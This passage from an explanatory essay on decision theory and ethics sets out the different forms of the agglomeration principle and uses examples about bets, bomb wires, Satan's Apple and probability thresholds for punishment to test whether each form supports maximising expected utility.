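# The agglomeration principle and the case for maximising expected utility

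## What the agglomeration principle says

In ethics and decision theory, the agglomeration principle is the claim that if each of two choices is permissible, then making both is permissible. It seems obvious, and philosophers have relied on it to argue, among other things, that a rational person maximises expected utility. But about half a dozen separate claims go by this name or closely resemble it, and some of them are false. Anyone judging an argument from the principle therefore has to find out which claim the argument needs.

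A friend offers Nora one bet on the toss of a fair coin and another on the roll of a fair die. The coin bet pays her $150 on heads and costs her $100 on tails. The die bet pays her $150 on an even number and costs her $100 on an odd one. She can take either bet, both or neither, and she must decide before the coin or the die lands. Nora can afford to lose $100, but losing $200 would leave her short on the rent. She would gladly take either bet if it were the only one on offer, but she doesn't want to take both. Whether she is making a mistake depends on the version of the agglomeration principle.

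### Gambles, utility and preference

Nora's bets are *gambles*, options whose payoff depends on the actual state of the world. The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability. The coin bet has an expected value of ½ × $150 − ½ × $100 = $25, and so does the die bet. Taking both gives Nora a 25% chance of gaining $300, a 50% chance of gaining $50 and a 25% chance of losing $200, for an expected value of $50. Someone who chose by expected value would take both.

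*Expected utility* is the same average taken over utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome. Utilities need not be proportional to money. Suppose Nora's run like this:

| Change in Nora's money | −$200 | −$100 | $0 | +$50 | +$150 | +$300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −320 | −100 | 0 | 40 | 120 | 200 |

A single bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 120 − ½ × 100 = 10, while the pair has an expected utility of ¼ × 200 + ½ × 40 − ¼ × 320 = −10.

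| Package | Expected value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | $0 | 0 |
| Coin bet only | $25 | 10 |
| Die bet only | $25 | 10 |
| Both bets | $50 | −10 |

*Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a holiday example to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and she finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has a utility of ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, which describes her preferences equally well because only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information.

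To *prefer* one option to another, in this literature, is to judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. To be *indifferent* is to judge the two equally good. An agent's preferences are *incomplete*, or have gaps, when for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent. A slight improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If one option comes with an extra dollar, someone who was indifferent will now prefer it, but someone with a gap will still have no preference. Gaps are easy to find. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone has to be able to rank making two more people literate against having two more people live to sixty.

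A choice is *permissible* if the agent prefers no available alternative to it, and *required* if it is the only permissible one. Whether a choice is permissible or required therefore depends on what else is on offer. When the coin bet is the only bet on offer, Nora is required to take it, since 10 is greater than 0. When all four packages are on offer, taking the coin bet alone and taking the die bet alone are both permissible, so neither is required.

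The standard case for expected utility does not mention agglomeration at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) laid down four axioms for preferences over lotteries, that is, gambles with known probabilities:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
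- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, she finds some lottery between A and C exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same.

They proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when one can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Independence is the axiom people most famously break, in a lottery problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and many who break it do not seem irrational. Independence puts X into a lottery with something else, so the agent ends up with one *or* the other. This matters for agglomeration because Nora's trouble is about having one bet *and* the other, and none of the four axioms is about doing two things together.

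### Two rights and two wrongs

The plain permission form, "if A is permissible and B is permissible, then doing both is permissible", is false. Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) gives a counterexample. Susan, who works for a bomb squad, can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire. If she cuts both, the bomb explodes and kills several innocent people, including her. It is therefore permissible for her to cut either wire alone, but not both.

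Huemer's repair is a clause. His principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", covers only acts that are appropriate *whether or not* the agent performs the other one. ("Appropriate" is his umbrella word for what is permissible and also for what is best.) Susan's wires fall outside it, because once she has cut the blue wire she must leave the red one alone. Put in terms of permission, this is the *conditional form*:

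> If A is permissible whether or not the agent does B, and B is permissible whether or not she does A, then doing both is permissible.

The clause requires two comparisons for each act. That A is permissible whether or not the agent does B means that she does not prefer B alone to doing both, and does not prefer doing nothing to doing A alone. Nora prefers the coin bet alone to no bet (10 against 0), but she prefers the die bet alone to both bets (10 against −10). So the conditional form does not apply to her, and she can accept it without inconsistency.

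Drop the clause and assess each act as though the other were not in question, and the result is the *separate-assessment form*:

> If A is permissible when the agent assesses it on its own, and so is B, then doing both is permissible.

Susan's bomb refutes this as a general claim. A defender might restrict it to acts that do not change each other's effects. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do, while a coin bet wins $150 or loses $100 whatever happens with the die. But Nora is a counterexample even to the restricted claim. Her bets do not change each other's payoffs, but each changes what the other's payoffs are worth to her, since a second $100 loss hurts more than the first. A defender of the separate-assessment form for bets must also rule out this kind of interaction, which requires a claim about what people should care about.

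The form has a serious defender in ethics, though not in the theory of betting. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney argues that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would prevent worse, should judge every simple option within its own choice situation. A compound of several options then gets its moral status, if it has one, only from the statuses of its parts and the rules of deontic logic. Tarsney's reason is that a deontologist will typically not tell one lie now even to keep herself from telling five equally wrong lies later, so wrongs don't add up across choices. He imagines a mad ethicist with four buttons. The red one texts a friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, the yellow one does both and the blue one does neither. Pressing yellow is a single motion, but Tarsney counts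 it as two choices and judges each separately. He admits that he hasn't worked out how to tell where one choice ends and another begins, and that this may be fatal to his proposal. An answer would settle Nora's case, where the dispute is over whether she faces two choices or one choice among four packages.

Huemer pairs his principle with one for refusals, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right": if A is inappropriate whether or not the agent does B, and B is inappropriate whether or not she does A, then doing both is inappropriate. The "whether or not" clauses are needed here too. If Susan's bomb were rewired so that cutting only one wire set it off and cutting both made it safe, it would be wrong to cut either wire alone but right to cut both. The same can happen with bets. A cautious man who turns down every even chance of losing $100 would refuse a bet that pays $150 on heads and loses $100 on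 tails, and he would also refuse the reverse bet on the same coin toss. But taking both would guarantee him $50.

*the biggest problem with deontology the aggregation problem*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that discusses another paper of Huemer's, contains a harder case. One computer program steals $1 from A and gives B $2, and a separate program steals $1 from B and gives A $2. A moderate deontologist will presumably forbid running either program, but running both leaves each person a dollar better off, and it is hard to see who could complain. The case refutes the refusal form without the clause. It counts against Huemer's version only if taking the dollar from A is still wrong once the other program has given A $2. Anyone who thinks it is must either call the harmless pair wrong too or give up the principle.

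For an agent whose verdicts come from preferences among packages, the refusal form with its clause is nearly trivial. If A is impermissible given B, she prefers an available option, B alone, to the pair, so the pair is impermissible. This uses only half the premise. The permission form follows less directly, because its premises compare the pair with A alone and with B alone but not with doing neither. Huemer argues against rules that set a threshold of acceptable risk and apply it to acts one at a time, and such rules can violate either form.

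### Obligations

In moral philosophy, "the agglomeration principle" usually means a different claim, that if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. This *obligation form* comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*, a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright started deontic logic as an active field. In the reprint of that paper, *Deontic Logic*, von Wright (1957) takes permission as basic. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if *not* doing it is forbidden. He adds that "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of the two is.

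Those few rules are enough to show why obligations combine and permissions do not. With two acts there are four combinations: both, A without B, B without A, and neither. If A is obligatory, every combination that lacks A is forbidden. If B is obligatory, every combination that lacks B is forbidden. Between them the two obligations strike out everything except doing both, so doing both is obligatory. Permission is much weaker. For A to be permitted, *some* permitted combination has to contain A, and for B to be permitted some permitted combination has to contain B, but these can be different combinations. In symbols, with P for "permitted":

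P(A) holds if and only if P(A and B) or P(A and not B)

P(B) holds if and only if P(A and B) or P(B and not A)

Suppose P(A and not B) and P(B and not A) are true and P(A and B) is false. Then A and B are each permitted, but doing both is forbidden.

Von Wright himself observes that a man may be free to promise someone a thing or not, and free to give it or not, and still be forbidden to promise it and not give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* has a starker example, in which two people are drowning and a bystander can save either but not both. Saving each is permitted, but saving both is impossible. Looking for hidden obligations behind such permissions does not help. David Boylan's *Putting oughts together* (2023), which defends the obligation form, describes a diner who likes pie and cannoli equally, and better than anything else on the menu, but will feel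 ill after more than one dessert. She ought to have one or the other, but it is false that she ought to have the pie and false that she ought to have the cannoli. Nora is in the same position with her bets when she chooses among her four packages.

Tarsney's proposal relies on deontic logic to transfer a status from the parts to the whole, but von Wright's rules transfer only obligation, not permission. The derivation also works only if one assesses both obligations over the same four combinations. If one assesses them separately, the obligation form fails as easily as the permission form. Nora is required to take the coin bet if it is offered alone, and the same is true of the die bet. But if she is offered both, she is required *not* to take the pair.

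Philosophers have attacked the obligation form on other grounds. The name goes back to Bernard Williams, whose 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency" was about people with two obligations they cannot both meet. If such a person ought to do each, then by agglomeration he ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", it is false that he ought to do both, because he can't. Williams avoided this contradiction by keeping "ought implies can" and giving up agglomeration, arguing that nobody in that position thinks he ought to do both, only that he ought to do each. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Mathieu Beirlaen finds this too drastic. If Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and ought not to fight, then surely he ought to do alternative service, but the usual derivation of that conclusion has to combine the two obligations. Beirlaen would allow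 agglomeration whenever the person can do both things.

Frank Jackson's 1985 objection, which Fabrizio Cariani quotes in *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics*, does not involve an impossibility. Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots at each other. If exactly one of them swerves, they miss. If neither swerves, they collide, and if both swerve, the collision is worse. Both are too proud to swerve, so neither will. Jackson holds that Attila ought to swerve and that Genghis ought to swerve, but not that they ought both to swerve. Boylan replies that "ought" changes its meaning between the premises, since one is about what Attila should bring about and the other about what Genghis should. As for how things should go overall, only one of them should swerve, and it does not matter which. Cariani also suspects an equivocation. The reply seems right, but the conditional form of the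 principle does not depend on it. Huemer notes that Jackson's cases are not counterexamples to his own principle. The chariot case is not one because swerving is a bad idea for Attila if Genghis swerves.

Even Boylan gives up agglomeration for one sense of "ought", the one in "the bus ought to arrive by ten". He imagines an office of 26 people who each take about one sick day a month. Alice should be in today, and so should each of the other 25, but it is false that everyone should be in. Events can each be highly probable without it being highly probable that they all happen, so an argument about gambles goes wrong if it moves from "this bet should turn out well", said of each bet, to "these bets should all turn out well".

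### Preferences and prices

The remaining two forms do not involve permission or obligation. *Additivity of preference* is the claim that if an agent prefers C to A and D to B, then she prefers C and D together to A and B together. Let C be taking the coin bet, A refusing it, D taking the die bet, and B refusing it. Nora prefers taking each bet to refusing it, but she prefers refusing both to taking both, so her preferences violate additivity.

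According to the *package principle*, the price of a set of bets is the sum of the prices of the individual bets. Writers on betting rely on it when they argue that someone who finds each of several bets fair must find the whole set fair. It is more demanding than additivity. Anyone whose prices add up, and who always prefers what she prices higher, also satisfies additivity, because two larger numbers have a larger sum than two smaller ones. Going by expected value in dollars satisfies both principles ($25 and $25 make $50). Nora satisfies neither, since each bet alone is worth something to her but the pair is worth less than nothing.

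### What an argument to expected utility would have to show

Nora maximises expected utility, calculated in the orthodox way from the utilities in the table, so she satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. She nonetheless violates the separate-assessment form, additivity and the package principle. None of those three, unrestricted, can therefore be used to argue that a rational person may have whatever utilities she likes so long as she maximises their expectation, because each implies that Nora is irrational. The three principles suit someone whose utility is proportional to money, and an argument from any of them needs a separate reason why Nora's should be. Restating the stakes in units of utility does not supply that reason, because her utility for losing $200 is −320, which is not twice −100.

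Nora does not violate the conditional form, which is also far more plausible. But anyone who argues from it has to show that every rule other than expected utility violates it, since a principle that a rival also obeys gives no reason to prefer expected utility to that rival. If the argument uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, it also needs a further premise to derive independence, because the conditional form is about doing two things together and independence is about getting one thing or another by chance.

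## How to test whether a decision rule obeys the principle

Two acts make four packages: *neither*, *A only*, *B only* and *both*. To test a decision rule, one ranks all four by the rule and checks the ranking against each form of the principle. Listing all four helps because people who consider two choices separately often miss a bad combination. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker gave people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The other was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. With real money at stake, 28% of participants took the sure gain and the risky loss, which gave them a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give the same chances of gain and loss, but with an outcome 10p better in each case. When the researchers listed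 the four combinations and asked people to choose one, nobody in the laboratory chose the sure gain with the risky loss.

The test goes as follows:

1. Write out the total payoff of each package in every state of the world.
2. Rank the four packages by the rule.
3. For the conditional form, compare *A only* with *neither*, *both* with *B only*, *B only* with *neither*, and *both* with *A only*. In each pair the first package adds one act to the second. If adding the act never makes things worse, the premise holds, and the rule violates the form if any package ranks above *both*.
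4. For the separate-assessment form, make only the two comparisons with *neither*. If *A only* and *B only* each rank at least as high, the rule violates the form if any package ranks above *both*.
5. For additivity, check that *both* ranks above *neither* whenever *A only* and *B only* each do. (Where the choice is between two gambles, put the alternative gamble in the place of refusing.)
6. For the package principle, find the sure sum that is exactly as good as each package. The sum for *both* must equal the other two added together.

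A single violation shows that a rule breaks a form of the principle. Showing that a rule always obeys a form requires a proof, because passing on one set of four packages shows very little.

Step 1 calls for total payoffs because people often apply a sensible rule to one part of a package at a time, a habit that economists call *narrow bracketing*. *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) tested for this by splitting the same totals in different ways. Online workers decoded sequences of letters for money. One group chose between 15 sequences for $6 in total and 30 sequences for a larger total. Another group had to do 15 sequences and would receive $2 regardless, and chose between no extra work for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for a larger extra payment. The totals were identical, so anyone who ranked totals would have asked the same price for the additional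 work in either group. In one scenario, the first group wanted $2.88 on average and the second group $2.07. A rule can be checked the same way on paper, since moving part of the payoff from the options into the background should not change which package the rule chooses.

The conclusion of the conditional and separate-assessment forms is about the package of both acts, which ordinary English can obscure. "It is permissible to run these hundred small risks" can mean that each risk is permissible, or that running all hundred is. The first reading can be true when the second is false, as with Susan, who may cut either wire but not both. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, argues that because of this ambiguity, Tom Dougherty fails to show that non-consequentialists cannot make sense of ordinary judgements about acceptable risk.

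### Why a complete and transitive ranking obeys the conditional form

Suppose the rule gives a complete and transitive ranking of the four packages, and suppose the premise of the conditional form holds. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". Then:

1. *Both* ≽ *B only*, because A is permissible given B.
2. *Both* ≽ *A only*, because B is permissible given A.
3. *A only* ≽ *neither*, because A is permissible without B.
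4. *Both* ≽ *neither*, from lines 2 and 3 by transitivity.

No package ranks above *both*, so doing both is permissible.

The first three lines depend on completeness. The premise is only that the agent does not *prefer* B alone to doing both. If her preferences are complete, she must then either prefer doing both or be indifferent. If they have gaps, neither may be true, and she can violate the conditional form, as can some agents with imprecise credences (degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one).

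The argument uses transitivity only at line 4, but there it needs indifference to be transitive as well as preference. Suppose a man ranks options by expected value but is indifferent between any two that differ by less than $10. He has two subscriptions that he never uses, each costing $6. Keeping either one is permissible whether or not he keeps the other, because it adds only $6 to his costs. But keeping both costs $12, so he prefers to keep neither. His preferences are complete and contain no cycles, yet he violates the conditional form. Many sensible people ignore small costs in this way, so the conditional form is a substantive constraint.

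The proof extends to any finite number of acts if each is permissible whatever the agent does about the rest. Adding the missing acts to a package one at a time never makes it worse, so the package with every act in it is at least as good as any other.

The principle also has a version for requirements, which says that if adding each act always makes things strictly better, then doing them all is required. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, prove something close to this with a choice of clothes for a party. Suppose someone's green pants go better than any other pants with every combination of shoes, socks and so on. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. Swapping in the green pants would improve any outfit without them, so every best outfit includes them.

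The derivation does not involve probability or utility. Any rule that gives each package a number and prefers higher numbers is complete and transitive, and so obeys the conditional form. Such rules include expected utility; maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible payoff; risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's rule that lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes; and the perverse rule of choosing whatever has the lowest expected value. An argument that rests on the conditional form alone therefore cannot single out expected utility, at least when the agent applies each rule to total payoffs.

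### Why expected utility fails the separate-assessment form

Nora's utilities came from a made-up table, but a standard utility function gives the same result. Omar has $100, and his utility is the natural logarithm of his total wealth. He is offered a coin bet that would win him $80 or lose him $40. Taking it gives him an average log of ½ ln 180 + ½ ln 60 = 4.644, against ln 100 = 4.605 for refusing, so he takes it. If he took the same bet twice, with one toss settling both, he would end up with $260 or $20. The average log would then be 4.278, which is less than 4.605, so he refuses the pair.

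| Package | One toss settles both bets | A separate toss for each bet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| First bet only | 4.644 | 4.644 |
| Second bet only | 4.644 | 4.644 |
| Both | 4.278 | 4.610 |

Omar violates the separate-assessment form, because each bet is permissible when assessed on its own but taking both is not. The first $40 loss would take 40% of his wealth, while the second would take two thirds of what remained. He does not violate the conditional form, because its premise is false. Once he has the first bet, adding the second lowers his expected utility from 4.644 to 4.278.

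With a separate toss for each bet, Omar likes the pair better than nothing, but less than a single bet. He still violates the separate-assessment form, but his preferences satisfy additivity, since he prefers each bet to refusing it and both to neither. They violate the package principle, because a single bet is worth $3.92 to him and the pair only 48 cents. (With one toss for both, the pair is worth *minus* $27.89, and additivity fails too.) Preferences in a single example can violate one form and satisfy another, which is a good reason to check each form separately.

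Some people with curved utilities can safely assess separate tosses one at a time. One example is a person whose utility for a change of x dollars is −e^(−x/100). Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion* because her attitude to a given bet does not depend on how rich she is. With this utility, Omar's bet has an expected utility of −0.971, against −1 for refusing. For two bets with payoffs x and y, the exponential of the sum is the product of the exponentials. If the bets are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the other, the average of that product is the product of the averages. The pair then has an expected utility of −(0.971)² = −0.942, which is higher than that of a single bet, and its cash value is exactly twice that of one bet. If one toss settles both bets, however, the pair's expected utility is −1.214, so she should refuse it.

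Rabin and Weizsäcker show that this exception is almost the only one. Suppose someone assesses every decision separately, and the amount she would give up to avoid a gamble changes when a fixed sum is added to all its payoffs. Then there is some pair of independent two-option decisions in which she will pay to avoid risk in one but refuse to avoid it for less in the other. Reversing both choices would leave her with the same risk and more money. In their experiment, the people who chose badly gave up 10p to avoid risk among gains, taking £2.40 instead of an average of £2.50, and then took a risk among losses that would have cost nothing to avoid. If the gambles can be correlated, even someone with constant absolute risk aversion can make this mistake, and only someone who is risk-neutral is sure to avoid it. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) generalises their insight to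 people who divide their decisions into groups and assess each group separately, showing that no nontrivial division is compatible with dominance.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove a related result that covers work and goods as well as gambles. Given some continuity assumptions, separate and joint assessment agree in every possible choice only if the money value of two bundles together is the sum of their values apart, which is the package principle. Anyone who argues that people should judge each choice on its own, whatever the choices are, is therefore assuming that their values add up.

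### Infinitely many choices

The proof for many acts adds the missing acts one at a time. With infinitely many acts, this process never finishes, and the conditional form can fail even for complete and transitive preferences. The best-known example is Satan's Apple, from Arntzenius and colleagues. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.

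Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the outcomes in this story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Eve's utility for eating a piece equals its size, and expulsion has a utility of −10. Taking the first n pieces gives her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, taking none gives her 0, and taking them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9.

Every selection of pieces has a utility, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose we hold fixed what Eve does with all the pieces but one. Taking that piece gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled, because one piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She is therefore required to take it, whatever else she takes. Yet taking all the pieces is nine units worse than taking none. Transitivity doesn't rule this out, because it can link only a finite number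 of steps. Her utility approaches 1 as she adds pieces, but no finite number of additions gets her to the whole apple.

Eve has no best selection, since she could always add one more piece to any finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that there is no single answer to what she should do, only a ranking of better and worse selections, though they suggest that a very large finite number would do well. The conditional form can also fail where a best option exists. They describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so saying "0" on any given occasion is permissible whatever he says on the others. But if he says "0" every time he gets nothing, when always saying "1" would have won him the prize. The version for requirements is more robust. If a best selection exists,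 and adding each act always makes things strictly better, then the best selection must contain every act, by the same reasoning as with the green pants.

Expected value does no better with infinitely many bets. In another of their puzzles, Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails. His first bet pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses $1 if tails never comes. The second loses $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and pays $21 on toss 3. The series continues this way, with each bet losing $1 more than the previous bet gains on the same toss. The expected values are $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, all positive, and the expected value of the first n bets rises towards $2. But anyone who takes them all is certain to lose $1. Some theorists avoid such cases by requiring utilities to have an upper limit, but that does not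 help with Eve, whose utilities stay between −10 and 1 and who faces no uncertainty about the payoffs.

Arntzenius and colleagues draw a version of the conditional form from arguments about betting, and reject it for infinite packages. Under their principle, someone who judges each bet favourable "when considered on its own" must judge the whole package favourable. The quoted phrase suggests the separate-assessment form, but they explain in a footnote that a bet counts as favourable only if it raises the expected gain *no matter which other bets the person accepts*.

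So far Eve has chosen all her pieces at once. Suppose Satan instead offers them one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece by the end of a fixed period. What she should do then depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she might commit to taking only the first million pieces and stay in the Garden. If she can't, and she is sure that taking one piece has no influence on her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece and be expelled. Planning to stop at a million would not help, because she would have as good a reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others. They compare her to an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece with only her interests at heart. Each should advise her to take it. In their view, she suffers because she cannot bind herself,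 not because she is irrational.

The binding would have to be very firm. They credit Jamie Dreier with the point that if Eve had an independent chance of even one in ten million of slipping at each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

Meacham rejects this defence because giving Eve the power to bind herself adds options and so changes the problem. Doing well in a different problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to ruin in this one. The excuse would be reasonable if *no* rule could do better without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can. Under his "cohesive" rule, an agent should do whatever belongs to the strategy that looks best by her initial beliefs and utilities, whether or not she could have bound herself to it. Eve may then stop after some finite number of pieces, but she doesn't have to. One drawback of the rule is that an alcoholic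 who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there even if he expects to drink once he arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

Meacham seems right that binding changes the problem, but his dispute with Arntzenius and colleagues is about choices made in sequence. When Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she has no later self to bind, and the conditional form still fails. An argument that applies this form to an endless series of bets therefore needs a further reason to think the whole series is as good as we would expect from its finite parts.

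### Which rules obey which forms

The table covers finitely many acts and assumes that the agent applies each rule to total payoffs, starting from a sure level of wealth. The separate-assessment column covers only optional bets whose payoffs add up, so it excludes cases like Susan's wires.

Maximin satisfies even the form restricted to take-it-or-leave-it bets, because it accepts a bet on its own only if the bet cannot lose money, and adding such a bet to anything else can't do harm. So even this form does not single out expected value. But maximin breaks the package principle when bets offset each other. It rejects each of the cautious man's two opposite bets on one coin toss, because each could lose $100, but accepts the pair, which guarantees a gain of $50. It breaks additivity in the same case, because it prefers a sure loss of $90 to either bet, but prefers the pair to a sure loss of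 $180. Risk-weighted expected utility includes ordinary expected utility as the special case of no extra weight, so Omar's failures count against the general rule but not against every version of it.

| Rule | Conditional form | Separate-assessment form | Additivity | Package principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility, logarithmic | Yes | No | No | No |
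| Expected utility, constant absolute risk aversion | Yes | Independent bets only | Independent bets only | Independent bets only |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | Independent bets only | Independent bets only |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, in general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected value, ignoring differences under $10 | No | No | Yes | No single price |

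## Using the principle against probability thresholds and absolute priorities

Any rule that ranks whole packages completely and transitively obeys the conditional form, so philosophers have aimed it mainly at moral rules that judge acts one at a time. The usual target is *absolutism*, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. But courts are never certain of guilt, so an absolutist needs a rule for acts that are only *probably* innocent of the forbidden feature. ("Permissible" here means morally permitted, whatever the agent happens to prefer.)

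Huemer considers three rules for an act that has a probability p of being of the forbidden kind:

- Zero tolerance: the act is wrong whenever p is above 0.
- Near-total tolerance: the absolute ban applies only when p is 1. Below that, good enough consequences can justify the act.
- Threshold: there is a limit t somewhere between 0 and 1. Above it the act is wrong regardless, and below it good enough consequences can justify the act.

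Zero tolerance for the risk of violating an absolute prohibition would close the criminal courts and forbid much else. Almost anything a person does might break a promise he has forgotten making, so if promise-breaking is absolutely wrong, he can do hardly anything. With near-total tolerance for risk, the prohibition would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. A probability threshold between these extremes seems a sensible compromise, and Huemer uses the conditional form of the agglomeration principle to argue against it.

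### Two defendants, two skiers and two artists

Suppose a judge may never run more than a 10% risk of punishing an innocent person. Two defendants come before her in unrelated cases, each 6% likely to be innocent, and convicting either would do enough good to justify a 6% risk. Her rule permits her to convict each defendant whether or not she convicts the other. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4%, so convicting both carries an 11.6% chance of punishing at least one innocent person, which the rule forbids. This violates the conditional form of the agglomeration principle. The same thing happens whenever each defendant's chance of being innocent is between about 5.1% and 10%.

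Jackson and Smith (2006) made the argument with two skiers in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Under his moral theory, he ought to kill an attacker who knows what he is doing, but never someone who is endangering others by accident. Each skier has an independent probability p of being oblivious, and shooting is wrong if the probability of killing an oblivious skier is over some limit. If p is just under the limit, the marksman ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one is oblivious is 2p − p², which can be over the limit, and in that case he ought not to shoot both.

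He might reply that he should judge each shot in isolation, and that the pair is fine because each shot is. Jackson and Smith then suppose that he has a single bullet and enough skill to hit both skiers with it. That one shot carries the full risk of 2p − p², so the theory forbids it. It seems absurd that he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Near-total tolerance can fail in the same way when the risks are linked. Suppose exactly one of two defendants is guilty and the evidence does not show which. Each conviction has a 50% chance of punishing an innocent person, so good enough consequences could justify either one alone, but convicting both is certain to punish an innocent person. Zero tolerance satisfies the conditional form of the principle, because two acts that carry no risk separately carry none together, but it is still a hopeless rule.

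Thresholds also cause trouble for people who think some *good* has absolute priority. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would outweigh any gain in lesser goods. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who could give it all to poor people or support one or both of two struggling artists. Without $10,000, each artist will give up art for a job at Wal-Mart. Suppose a chance of a masterpiece takes priority over everything else once it exceeds 10%, and each artist has a 6% chance of producing one. Then each gift is a mistake, whether or not the donor makes the other, because the money would do more for the poor. But the two gifts together have an 11.6% chance of producing a masterpiece, so making both is best. This violates Huemer's principle for refusals, that two wrongs don't make a right.

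### Limiting the total risk

The judge can repair her rule by adding up her risks. Once she has convicted A, convicting B would take her total risk over 10%, so she may convict B only if she acquits A. The premise of the conditional form is now false, so her rule no longer violates that form. Like Nora, who may take either bet but not both, the judge may convict either A or B but not both. The donor's problem disappears too, since after supporting one artist he does best to support the other.

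Huemer grants that this is plausible for pairs of acts, but not for policies that cover a great many. Suppose a court, far more cautious than any real one, convicts only when the chance of innocence is 0.01%, a thousandth of the limit. After 1,054 such convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 10%, and after a million it is practically 100%. A limit on the total risk would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

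Defenders of a probability threshold must also decide whose risks to count. If a jury must include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof has to rise towards certainty as the trials go on. If each juror counts only her own, the standard depends on who is on the jury, and two members of the same jury might even need different standards. In Huemer's example, one jury can convict at 95% confidence, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence.

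In Patrick Hawley's version of the repair, we first discard every option whose total risk is over the limit, then choose among the rest, perhaps by expected utility. Lee-Stronach (2018) shows in *Morality Under Risk* that the first step may discard every option. Suppose a doctor has to treat thirty patients, each of whom is 90% likely to respond to drug A and 10% likely to respond to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A is plainly the best plan, but it has a 96% chance of harming somebody. Switching any patient to drug B makes that chance higher, so even a limit of 95% rules out every option.

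A limit on total risk therefore satisfies the conditional form, and the case against it rests on its verdicts about large numbers of acts.

### Limiting the risk to each person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a different repair, proposed by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch. On their view, the limit protects individuals, and a group has no separate right that none of its members be wrongly punished. The judge therefore needs to check only whether she is exposing any *particular* person to more than a 10% risk of wrongful punishment. Neither defendant faces a risk above 6%, so she may convict both. A huge court system is also acceptable if the risk to each defendant is small.

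This repair handles risks to different people, but not two risks to the same person. If one defendant faces two unrelated charges and is 6% likely to be innocent of each, he has an 11.6% chance of suffering at least one undeserved punishment. Under the repaired view, the judge may convict him on either charge whatever she does about the other, but she may not convict him on both. Huemer admits that such cases are rarer and that the repair makes some progress.

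His more damaging objection concerns a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end the war. Each would save many times more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
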